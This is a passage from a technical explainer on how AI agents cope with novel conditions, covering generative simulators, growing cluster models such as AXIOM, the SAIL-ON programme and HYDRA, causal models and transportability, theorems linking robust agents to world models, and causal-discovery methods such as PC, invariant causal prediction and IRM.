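Randomisation can also produce combinations that nobody has considered. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways. But independent draws very rarely produce some combinations that are common in reality, such as children and confusing costumes at Halloween. Developers therefore have to generate rare conditions more often than they really occur, and need some idea of which ones matter.

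Generative simulators go further because a learned model creates the scene, so programmers don't have to build each object. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator. It adapts Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive worlds, to produce the camera and lidar data that a car would receive. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road. The simulator could generate both without Waymo's cars having encountered them, because the underlying model had learned from a much wider range of video than driving footage.

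Such a simulator can, to some extent, contain things its makers did not think of. A general video model includes many things that Waymo's engineers never listed, and random sampling may combine them in surprising ways. But tornadoes and elephants are known phenomena, and an engineer still has to ask for one or recognise its importance when it appears. A vehicle invented next year will be missing from the video that trained the simulator. The simulated elephant may also move unlike a real one, and Waymo would have little footage of elephants in traffic to check it against. A car can then learn the wrong response to a situation that the simulator appears to cover.

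Developers can also get around the limits of their imagination by generating changes from what an agent actually does. Singh and colleagues did this for training as well as testing, by altering 4,000 tasks so that each broke an assumption behind a successful attempt. This meant that nobody had to list possible assumptions beforehand. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on three different sets of 8,000 tasks. The first set contained only ordinary tasks, the second combined 4,000 ordinary tasks with altered versions of 4,000 different ones, and the third contained 4,000 tasks in both ordinary and altered form.

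| Training tasks | Success on ordinary tests | Success on altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary and altered, different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary and altered, same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Ordinary training widened the gap in success between ordinary and altered tests from 29 to 46 points. Training on altered tasks raised success on altered tests and lowered it little, if at all, on ordinary ones. Success on altered tests rose to 37.9% when the model was also trained to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

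The test tasks were new to the model, but the same pipeline had altered them, using the same four categories of change: what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, and how the environment responds. The gains were much smaller on another set of tasks, where success on altered tests rose from 2.7% to 5.0%. This suggests that practice with surprises helps most with surprises of a similar kind. The researchers also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, so the training excluded any change it could not handle.

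### Models that add parts themselves

All of these expansions take place before the system is in use. A growing model can add a part when an observation does not fit any of the existing ones. The usual mathematics for this is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. The customers represent observations and the tables represent clusters. After n observations, with nₖ of them in cluster k, the probabilities for the next one are

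existing cluster k: nₖ ÷ (n + α)
new cluster: α ÷ (n + α),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. A larger α produces more clusters.

Suppose a system has measured the lengths of 99 insects and sorted them into two clusters. One has 60 insects of about 10 mm and the other has 39 of about 20 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm in each. If α is 1, the probability that the next object belongs to a new cluster is 1 ÷ (99 + 1), or 1%.

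The next object turns out to be 24 mm long, which is four standard deviations above the nearest average. To update the probabilities, multiply the weight of each option by how well it predicts 24 mm. For the 20 mm cluster, the weight is 39 and the probability density at 24 mm is 0.000134, which gives 0.0052. The calculation for a new cluster needs an assumption about how long unknown things tend to be. Take a wide bell curve, centred on 15 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm. Its density at 24 mm is 0.0266, and the weight is α = 1, so the product is also 0.0266. The 10 mm cluster contributes almost nothing. The probability of a new cluster is therefore

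0.0266 ÷ (0.0266 + 0.0052) ≈ 84%.

A twig, which previously had no possible place in the model, now probably gets its own cluster. An object of 23 mm would have only a 14% chance of starting a new cluster, because the 20 mm cluster fits it much better. A new cluster shows that the object is unlike the others, but it has no name, so a person still has to identify the object as a twig.

The value of α is an assumption about how often new kinds of thing appear. For the delivery robot with 2,000 unusual events in its log, α = 1 gives a 0.05% chance that the next event is of a new kind, whatever those events are. To match the Good–Turing estimate of 3% for the same log, the designer would have to set α to about 62. A model that grows can therefore still give too low a probability to new kinds of event.

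*AXIOM* (2025) uses a version of this rule in an agent that learns simple video games. The agent has four sets of clusters and can add to each. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third contains kinds of motion, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth records which motion and reward tend to follow a given situation, including the player's action and the nearest other object.

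For each new observation, the agent scores how well every existing cluster predicts it. If the best score reaches a threshold, the agent adds the observation to that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new cluster, up to a fixed maximum. The threshold is log p₀ + log α, where p₀ is the observation's density under an empty cluster. Unlike the restaurant process, this method always makes a definite choice and ignores cluster sizes. In the insect example, the agent would start a new cluster even for the 23 mm object, because the object's density is only 0.0044 under the 20 mm cluster, compared with 0.029 under an empty one.

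Such a rule creates many clusters from single events, so every 500 frames the agent looks for clusters in the last set to merge. It keeps a merge only if the simpler model scores better on its predictions of reward and motion. Merging also lets the agent generalise. If a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in several places and the agent lost points each time, merging those events teaches it that hitting the bottom is bad anywhere.

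The researchers compared AXIOM with two strong deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games they had designed for the purpose. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, and its score was its total reward averaged over ten runs. AXIOM beat both on six games, sometimes by a wide margin. On Hunt it scored 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better of the two on Aviate and Jump. The researchers claim that it was level or ahead on every game, but in their own table of results it came last on Cross (−68, against −48 and −27) and Drive (−49, against −37 and −45). AXIOM needed at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

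Without merging, the agent's score fell from 206 to 48 on Hunt and from 190 to 45 on Gold. On Cross, the agent did better without merging, apparently because early merges led it to explore less.

The most relevant experiment changed the objects' appearance halfway through a game. The agent still identified the objects when their shapes changed, but when their colours changed, it created new object types and had to learn how they behaved, so its score dropped a little and then recovered. Telling the agent to rely on shape could prevent the drop, but the researchers had to know that colours might change.

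AXIOM can add new types of object but not new types of property. Its designers specified that each object has a position, a colour and a shape, and moves in roughly straight segments. If a poisonous fruit had exactly the same colour and shape as a safe one, the agent would put both in one type, however many types it was allowed. The games also use single-coloured shapes, which are much easier to separate than objects on a real street. The designers acknowledge that they built in these assumptions by hand, and they hope future versions will learn them from data.

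### Agents that repair their model

Most AI agents depend on their developers to update them. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a four-year programme on agents that could adapt by themselves. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, AI had mastered games with rigid rules such as Go, but troops have to deal with surprise enemy actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

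The hardest part of testing such agents is keeping their designers from knowing the novelties in advance. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same people had often designed both the agent and the novelty, so it was never truly unexpected. SAIL-ON had ten teams designing agents and six evaluating them, with a firewall between the two groups. Test domains included Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition. The teams agreed on eight types of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. In chess, for example, a novel relation might be that rooks and bishops swap starting positions, and a novel event might be that captured pieces return to the board after a delay.

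In each trial, an agent first played under normal conditions, and the evaluators introduced a novelty at a point unknown to it. They measured how soon the agent detected the change, how often it raised a false alarm beforehand, and how well it performed afterwards. They compared its performance with that of a standard agent that had no way to adapt:

reaction performance = new agent after the change ÷ standard agent before it
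relative improvement = new agent after ÷ (new agent after + standard agent after).

Suppose the standard agent wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the new agent wins 60% after it. The new agent's reaction performance is then 0.75, because it wins less often than the standard agent did before the change. Its relative improvement is 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that it did no better than the standard agent after the change.

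*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski et al., 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent framework for problems of this kind. HYDRA's designers write a model of the environment in PDDL+, a planning language that can express the agent's actions, sudden events such as collisions, and continuous processes such as a ball in flight. Each part of the model is separate, so the agent can correct the model's value for gravity without relearning how things bounce.

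The agent has up to three monitors, depending on the domain. One looks for objects that the model does not recognise. Another compares the reward the agent receives with the prediction of a neural network trained under normal conditions. The third simulates the agent's plan and compares the predicted states with the observed ones, using the inconsistency score

C = (1 ÷ T) Σ γⁱ × distance(observed stateᵢ, predicted stateᵢ),

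where T is the length of the record, i is the time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor γⁱ gives later steps less weight, because small measurement errors accumulate over time. Designers can adapt the score to each game. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, it is 50 for each pig whose survival the agent predicted wrongly, plus the error in the maximum height of the bird, added up over the shots.

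When the score stays too high, HYDRA searches for changes to the model that would explain what happened. It tries each change from a basic list, such as adding a fixed amount to one of the numbers in the model, and after each one it simulates the plan again and recalculates the score. It then tries further changes on top of earlier ones until the score falls below a threshold, which is 10 in Science Birds.

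An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The model assumes gravity of 9.8 and an upward launch speed of 14, so a bird should reach a height of 14² ÷ (2 × 9.8), or 10. Someone has reduced gravity to 4, so the bird reaches 24.5. If the agent predicted the pigs correctly, the score is 14.5, which is over the threshold. The agent can change either gravity or speed in steps of 1. Reducing gravity to 8.8 lowers the score to 13.4, and raising the speed to 15 lowers it to 13.0, so a search that follows the lowest score keeps raising the speed. At a speed of 17, the predicted height is 14.7 and the score is 9.8, which is no longer over the threshold, so the search stops with the model's gravity still at 9.8.

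The repaired model now has the wrong speed as well as the wrong gravity. It predicts that the bird will reach its highest point in 1.7 seconds, but the bird actually takes 3.5. If the score included timing, the agent could tell the two explanations apart. A lower threshold would make the agent keep searching, but it would also trigger repairs in response to ordinary noise. For CartPole++, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the designers could set the threshold at only 0.009 because their model was very accurate.

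Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted to certain types of novelty after few interactions, and that a person can read the repairs because each one changes a named part of the model. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) likewise found, in an earlier test on the standard CartPole problem, that the method dealt "very quickly" with one class of novelties. Both claims are limited because the designers choose which numbers the agent may repair, and changing a number cannot add a quantity that the model lacks. If wind started to blow in Science Birds and the model had no wind, the agent could compensate only by distorting gravity or speed. Mohan and colleagues recommend including as many relevant quantities as is feasible, although each one slows planning. Engineers still have to add any new variable or sensor.

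It is unclear how much an agent gains from working out what has changed. Holder and colleagues report that describing a novelty did not significantly improve the SAIL-ON agents' ability to adapt to it. Singh and colleagues found signs of the opposite in language-model agents. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts at altered tasks. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. When the instructions described the change, the seven agents regained an average of 71.7% of their lost performance.

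The two findings may be compatible, because the descriptions differed in detail. SAIL-ON agents had to describe a novelty in terms of the eight types, and knowing that a change concerns "relations" doesn't help much in choosing a move, whereas knowing that a particular folder is read-only suggests a solution directly. The figures on diagnosis are also weaker evidence than those on disclosure. They come from a judge based on GPT-5.5, one of the models under test. In addition, a more capable agent might be better at both diagnosing and adapting without one causing the other.

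According to Holder and colleagues, some agents in SAIL-ON kept performing well without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. SAIL-ON's designers had not been aiming for this result.

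## Using causal structure to predict under changed conditions

Some SAIL-ON agents coped with novelty because their approach did not depend on the details that changed. Developers can get this advantage more deliberately by using causal models, which break a prediction into separate mechanisms. If one mechanism changes, a developer can keep the others and work out which predictions still hold.

### Structural causal models and interventions

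A structural causal model consists of a list of variables, a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism. The mechanism computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for every influence the model leaves out. The background terms have a probability distribution.

Take a clinic that records whether each patient was exposed to a virus (x), is infected (y) and has a fever (w). The graph is x → y → w, and the mechanisms are

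x = f₁(u₁)
y = f₂(x, u₂)
w = f₃(y, u₃),

where the u's are the background terms. Exposure does not appear in the third equation, which amounts to a claim that it causes fever only by causing infection. Suppose half of the patients were exposed, and that infection occurs in 80% of these and 20% of the rest. Fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others.

An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) write as do(x) in *External Validity*. If the clinic gives every patient a drug that removes fever, the third equation becomes w = 0 and the first two stay the same.

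Seeing that a patient has no fever is therefore different from removing the fever. Among patients who have no fever to begin with, 10% are infected, so P(y = 1 | w = 0) is 10%. But after the clinic gives everyone the drug, nobody has a fever and half of the patients are still infected, so P(y = 1 | do(w = 0)) is 50%. A model that has learned only correlations from the clinic's records would give 10% in both cases.

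### Predicting from causes and from effects

An unintended change can have the same form as an intervention. Suppose patients start taking a fever-reducing drug before they come to the clinic, so that only 20% of infected patients and no uninfected patients arrive with a fever. One program predicts infection from exposure, a cause of infection, and another predicts it from fever, an effect. The table shows how often each program is right without retraining.

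| Change at the clinic | Predicting from exposure | Predicting from fever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| Patients take a fever-reducing drug | 80% | 60% |
| A vaccine halves both infection rates | 65% | 90% |

The drug changes how infection produces fever, so it lowers the accuracy of only the program that relies on fever. Training a program on both exposure and fever would not have helped, because fever is the better predictor in the original data whenever the two disagree. The program would learn to rely on fever in those cases, and its accuracy would also drop to 60%. For an exposed patient without a fever, it would estimate a 31% chance of infection when the true figure is now 76%.

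The last row shows the limit of this advantage. A vaccine changes the mechanism that produces infection, so the program that relies on the cause does worse. Causes are the safer basis for prediction only if the mechanism that produces the target stays the same.

Predictions of an effect from its cause should often hold when the cause becomes more or less common. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) describes the principle of independence of cause and mechanism, which assumes that P(y|x), the probability of effect y given cause x, stays fixed when the distribution of x changes. For example, if the share of a clinic's patients who had been exposed to an infection rose from 50% to 90%, the infection rate among exposed patients would still be 80%. But the infection rate among patients without a fever would rise from 10% to 24%, even though infection still causes fever at the same rate.

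The direction of causation matters for covariate shift, which assumes that only the distribution of the inputs has changed. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that this assumption is natural when predicting an effect from its cause (causal) but suspect when predicting a cause from its effect (anticausal). *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011) suggests that a causal model of gene splicing might let biologists combine data from several species, if the splicing mechanism is similar in all of them.

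People often have to predict from effects because they cannot observe the causes. Fishery scientists, for example, cannot count the cod in the sea, so they estimate the stock from catches. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, explain that survey trawlers use standardised equipment, which keeps the relationship between stock and catch fairly stable. These surveys are expensive, so the scientists relied mostly on reports from commercial fishermen. A commercial fleet can get better at finding fish, which keeps its catches steady while the stock shrinks. The North Atlantic cod fishery collapsed in 1992, and Kummerfeld and Danks partly blame the assumption that the relationships in the scientists' models would not change.

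### Carrying a result to a new population

Causal structure can also show how to adjust a result for a new place. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment x affects an outcome y in each age group z. New York has an older population and has not run a trial. The transport formula is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z), summed over the values of z,

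where P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. It takes the result for each age group from the trial and weights it by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and 30 in the old. In a city that is 80% young, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14 points. In a city that is 20% young, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30, or 26 points. Using the first city's average to predict the second's would underestimate the benefit by almost half.

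The formula is valid only if the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities. To check this, the analyst draws a selection diagram, which is the causal graph with an extra node S and arrows from S to every variable whose mechanism or background causes might differ between the cities. Here S points to age. The missing arrows are the important assumptions, because each one is a claim that a mechanism is the same in both cities.

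The analyst then deletes all arrows into the treatment, since the trial assigned it at random, and looks for paths from S to the outcome. The formula holds if the analyst has measured the variables z in both cities, the treatment does not affect them, and holding x and z fixed blocks every such path. For example, holding age fixed blocks the path S → age → outcome. But a variable where two arrows on a path meet blocks that path unless the analyst holds the variable or one of its effects fixed.

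If S points only to the treatment, for instance because New Yorkers seek it more often, the analyst can ignore the difference. If S points directly to the outcome, no choice of z can block the path, so the formula does not apply. For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether the two populations have enough in common for a result to carry over.

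Adjusting for the wrong z can make a prediction worse than not adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers record language skills instead of age. Suppose half of the people in the trial city are old, so the average gain is 20 points, and that 80% of the old but only 20% of the young have good language skills. The gain among people with good skills is then 26 points, because most of them are old. In a second city with the same mix of ages, everyone learns languages early and has good skills. Weighting by skill predicts a gain of 26 points there, but the true gain is still 20.

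The analyst cannot detect this mistake from the trial data. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data compatible with a graph in which skill merely reflects age are also compatible with one in which skill itself affects the outcome, yet the two graphs require different formulas. The analyst therefore needs knowledge from outside the data to determine which graph is right.

A different formula applies to a variable that the treatment changes. If z is a biological marker, such as cholesterol level, through which a drug partly works, the weights should be P*(z|x), the distribution of the marker among people in the new population who take the drug. This assumes that nothing else influences both drug use and the marker.

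### A variable missing from the graph

Suppose half the people in the new city take another medicine that cancels the treatment's effect, while nobody in the trial city takes it. The average gain is then 5 points in the young and 15 in the old, so a city that is 80% young gains an average of 7 points instead of 14.

An analyst who knows about the medicine can add it to the graph, with an arrow from S. Age then no longer blocks every path from S to the outcome, so the check fails and the analyst knows not to use the formula. Recording who takes the medicine in the new city would not be enough to solve the problem, because nobody in the trial took it. But if the analyst doesn't know about the medicine, the graph passes the check and the formula gives 14 with no warning.

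The medicine is part of the outcome's background term. By drawing no arrow from S to the outcome, the analyst has assumed that everything in that term, including causes nobody has thought of, has the same distribution in both cities. Adding the arrow would be more cautious, but then the analyst could no longer use the trial to predict the effect in the new city. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that if S had arrows to every variable, it would be impossible to apply any findings from one population to another.

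Causal structure therefore protects against changes that the graph marks as possible, such as a different mix of ages, but not against a change in a variable missing from the graph. Kummerfeld and Danks call everything outside a model its context, and describe how a change in it can alter relationships inside the model. For example, a model in which a switch controls the lights is correct until the power goes out. Penicillin used to be very effective against *Staphylococcus aureus*, but mass production of the drug made resistant strains more common. A model with a single variable for all staph bacteria would have become wrong even if the original research contained no errors.

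Adding a missing variable to a model always leaves others out, and Kummerfeld and Danks argue that preparing for changes in context also involves a tradeoff. They show that no learning method can both keep its errors bounded when the context changes and be statistically consistent, meaning that it converges on the right answer as data accumulate.

### Do robust agents have to learn causal models?

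Many AI systems adapt to new conditions although nobody gave them a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The measure of performance is regret, which is how much less utility (the agent's score) an agent gets on average than the best possible policy would. The theorem requires low regret under every local intervention on the environment's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, for instance by fixing it, shifting it or reversing it. The agent must also do well under mixtures of these interventions, where one is chosen at random. The agent may know which intervention has occurred, which makes its task easier and the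 theorem stronger.

The result requires three further assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility, just as a classifier's label does not change the image. The best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. And whoever reconstructs the causal model from the agent's behaviour must know the utility function and the list of variables. Given all this, they can work out from the agent's choices both the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned cases such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

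The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent at the clinic decides whether to isolate patients, with no information about any individual one. It gains 1 point for isolating an infected patient, loses 1 for isolating a healthy one, and gets 0 for doing nothing. We want to find p, the probability that an exposed patient becomes infected, just by observing the agent's decisions.

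Mix two interventions. With probability q, a patient is exposed, and with probability 1 − q, the patient is certain to be healthy. The average score for isolating the patient is

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

The best policy is to do nothing when q is low and to isolate the patient once q exceeds 1/(2p). If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.625, then p, the infection rate among exposed patients, must be 0.8. The agent would never isolate unexposed patients under this mixture, so they need a different one, in which a patient is unexposed with probability q and certain to be infected with probability 1 − q. If p is now the infection rate among unexposed patients, isolating scores 1 − 2q(1 − p) on average, so the agent isolates when q is low and stops once q exceeds 1/(2(1 − p)). A switch at q = 0.625 then means that p is 0.2. The difference between 0.8 and 0.2 shows that exposure causes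 infection. Richens and Everitt work backwards in this way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those causes.

An imperfect agent's behaviour reveals less about p. If the agent can lose up to 0.1 points on average, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so p could be between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables to see how its errors grew with regret. The converse is also a theorem: an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any such intervention.

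They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To assess these patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same.

The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes the agent performs well under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables the agent cannot observe. Few, if any, real systems do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The theorem also does not cover most robots and game-playing agents, because their actions change the environment, but Richens and Everitt think it could be extended to them.

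The interventions in the theorem do not include adding a new variable to the environment. The theorem covers a change in how many people take the second medicine, provided that medicine was already on the list of variables, but not the invention of a new medicine. It also implies that if an agent has learned nothing about a variable that affects the best decision, some change in that variable will make the agent perform badly.

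The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Finding causes from data is difficult. Records of exposure and infection, for example, are usually compatible with either one causing the other, and an agent that cannot tell from its training data which is the cause cannot adapt to every change.

### New goals in an unchanged world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work to agents whose actions do change their environment, and considered new goals instead of new conditions. Here, a "world model" is an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The term is loosely defined in general, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

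The theorem concerns agents that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has a finite number of states, all of them reachable from one another, and the agent can see which one it is in. Its policy then determines an estimate of each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

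The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability. We ask it to make 100 attempts, and to choose at the start between the goal that the door opens at most k times and the goal that it opens more than k times. A good agent picks the more likely goal. If the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, the door opens on about 70% of attempts. We can therefore estimate this probability from the robot's choices, whether or not the robot stores the number or uses it to plan.

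Agents that pursue longer sequences must have more accurate models. For an outcome with a probability of 50% and a δ of 0.1, the maximum error is 24 percentage points when n is 11 and 7 points when n is 101. This requirement does not apply to agents that aim only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing useful about the transition probabilities even from an optimal agent of this kind.

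The bound is weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, the maximum error at n = 101 is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some unlikely transitions, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

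A further experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose actions partly at random. Agents that choose partly at random must still learn about their environment, although the model one can extract from them is less accurate, and the proof for this case requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for less general agents, which need only handle goals that offer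 a choice between two sequences.

These later theorems assume stationary environments, whose transition probabilities never change. An agent could therefore satisfy their conditions by learning exactly how a car responds to the steering wheel, and still steer badly after a flat tyre. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed conditions requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they usually do not show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent needs to know this to predict what happens when one of them changes.

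## Learning causal structure from data

An analyst needs the causal graph to draw a selection diagram, but often has only records, such as the clinic's columns for exposure, infection and fever. Some procedures recover part of the graph by testing which variables remain related when the analyst holds others fixed. Other procedures compare environments, which are settings such as hospitals or cities where some mechanisms may differ, and look for relationships that hold in all of them.

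### Testing for conditional independence

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. The PC algorithm, named after the first initials of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, builds a graph from tests for conditional independence. It starts with a link between every pair of variables. It works as follows on the clinic's records.

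1. It tests each pair on its own and removes the link if the two variables are unrelated. Here 74% of exposed patients have a fever, compared with 26% of the others, and the other two pairs are also related, so every link stays.
2. It tests each pair again among patients who have the same value of the third variable. Fever occurs in 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, with or without exposure. The algorithm therefore removes the link between exposure and fever, and records that infection separated them.
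3. It looks for a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour that did not separate them, both arrows must point to that neighbour. Infection did separate exposure and fever, so it is not a collider.

The result is exposure – infection – fever, without any arrows. Exposure could cause infection and infection cause fever, the chain could run backwards, or infection could cause both exposure and fever. All three graphs imply the same independences, so more records of the same kind cannot distinguish them. An analyst who knows that exposure comes before infection can draw the arrow from exposure to infection. The other arrow must then point from infection to fever, because the opposite direction would make infection a collider.

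Colliders are the only pattern of three variables that PC can orient without further information. Suppose one car in ten has no fuel and, independently, one in ten has a flat battery. Fuel and battery charge are unrelated, so PC removes the link between them in step 1 without conditioning on whether the car starts. It therefore draws arrows from both fuel and battery charge to whether the car starts. This fits the data, because among cars that fail to start, all those with fuel have flat batteries, compared with one in ten of those without fuel.

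PC assumes that the graph has no loops and that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only because of the graph's structure, not because two effects cancel out. For example, if a medicine lowers fever directly but raises it equally through a side effect, PC would remove the real link between the medicine and fever. PC can also remove a real link if the sample is small and a test misses a weak relationship, and one wrong removal can affect the direction of other arrows.

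A related algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), allows for hidden common causes. It begins like PC but runs extra tests, because separating two variables may now require holding fixed a variable that is not linked to either. It then marks both ends of each link. An arrowhead at a variable means this variable does not cause the other, a tail means it does, and a circle means the data do not determine which. A link with two arrowheads indicates a hidden common cause.

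For the clinic, FCI puts a circle at every end. For the car, it puts arrowheads at "starts" and circles at fuel and battery, because a hidden factor such as a careless owner could explain either link. FCI can infer more with a fourth variable. Suppose the records include whether the driver got to work on time, and fuel is unrelated to punctuality among cars that started and among cars that did not. FCI then infers that starting causes punctuality and that no hidden variable affects both. If one did, starting would be a collider between fuel and the hidden variable, so fuel and punctuality would be related among cars that did not start.

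FCI can therefore show that something is missing from the list of variables, but not what it is.

### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments can reveal causal directions that a single data set cannot. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on the fact that a target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with the target's own mechanism. The method tests every set of predictors and keeps those that work equally well in all environments. The faster of its two versions has four steps.

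1. For a set S of predictors, fit one regression to the data from all environments.
2. Calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.
3. Test whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean and variance as those in the others, correcting for the number of tests. Reject S if the p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 5%.
4. After testing every set, including the empty one, report the variables that appear in all of the accepted sets.

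Suppose the original clinic, where half of the patients are exposed, shares its records with a second clinic. The table shows what would happen, given plenty of data, if 90% of patients at the second clinic were exposed, if its patients took the fever-reducing drug from the previous section, or if both were true.

| Predictors of infection | More exposure | Fever drug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | Accept | Reject |
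| Exposure | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fever | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Exposure and fever | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| In every accepted set | Exposure | Nothing | Exposure |

In the first column, only one of the two accepted sets contains fever, so the method does not report it. In the second column, infection is equally common at both clinics, so a prediction that uses no variables works equally well at both. The method therefore accepts the empty set, which shares no variables with any other set, and reports nothing.

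The method guarantees that

P(reported variables ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α,

where S* is the true set of direct causes. The proof is short. If the test accepts S*, the variables common to all accepted sets must all belong to S*, and the test wrongly rejects S* with a probability of at most α. The analyst does not need to know what differs between the environments or to assume faithfulness.

An empty answer always satisfies this guarantee, and the method often gives one. With a single environment, the method always accepts the empty set, apart from test errors, so its answer is empty. Environments that barely differ have the same effect, as do samples too small for the tests to reject any set. Two highly correlated predictors can also produce an empty answer, because the method may accept sets that contain either one without the other. Adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of causes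 the method could identify with unlimited data.

The guarantee no longer holds if an environment changes the target's own mechanism. If the second clinic had vaccinated its patients, infection would be rarer at every level of exposure and fever, and the method would reject all four sets. The analyst would at least learn that an assumption was wrong. Environments also must not depend on an effect of the target, so the clinic could divide its records by year but not by whether patients had a fever.

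Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in ordinary data, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, but the method reports it only if it also belongs to every other accepted set. Checking every possible set is slow because each extra predictor doubles the number of sets, so 20 predictors give more than a million.

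### Invariant risk minimisation

None of these methods works directly on photographs, because a single pixel is not a cause of anything interesting. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns features and tests their stability at the same time. A network Φ turns each input into features, and weights β turn the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and there are E environments, IRM looks for the Φ and β that minimise

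(1 ÷ E) Σ Rᵉ(Φ, β), such that β is the best choice for Φ in every environment.

The condition is meant to exclude features whose relationship with the label varies, because their best weights would vary too. Since the exact problem is very hard to solve, developers use a penalty instead:

(1 ÷ E) Σ [Rᵉ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(Φ, β)‖²],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to β. It is zero when no small change in β would reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

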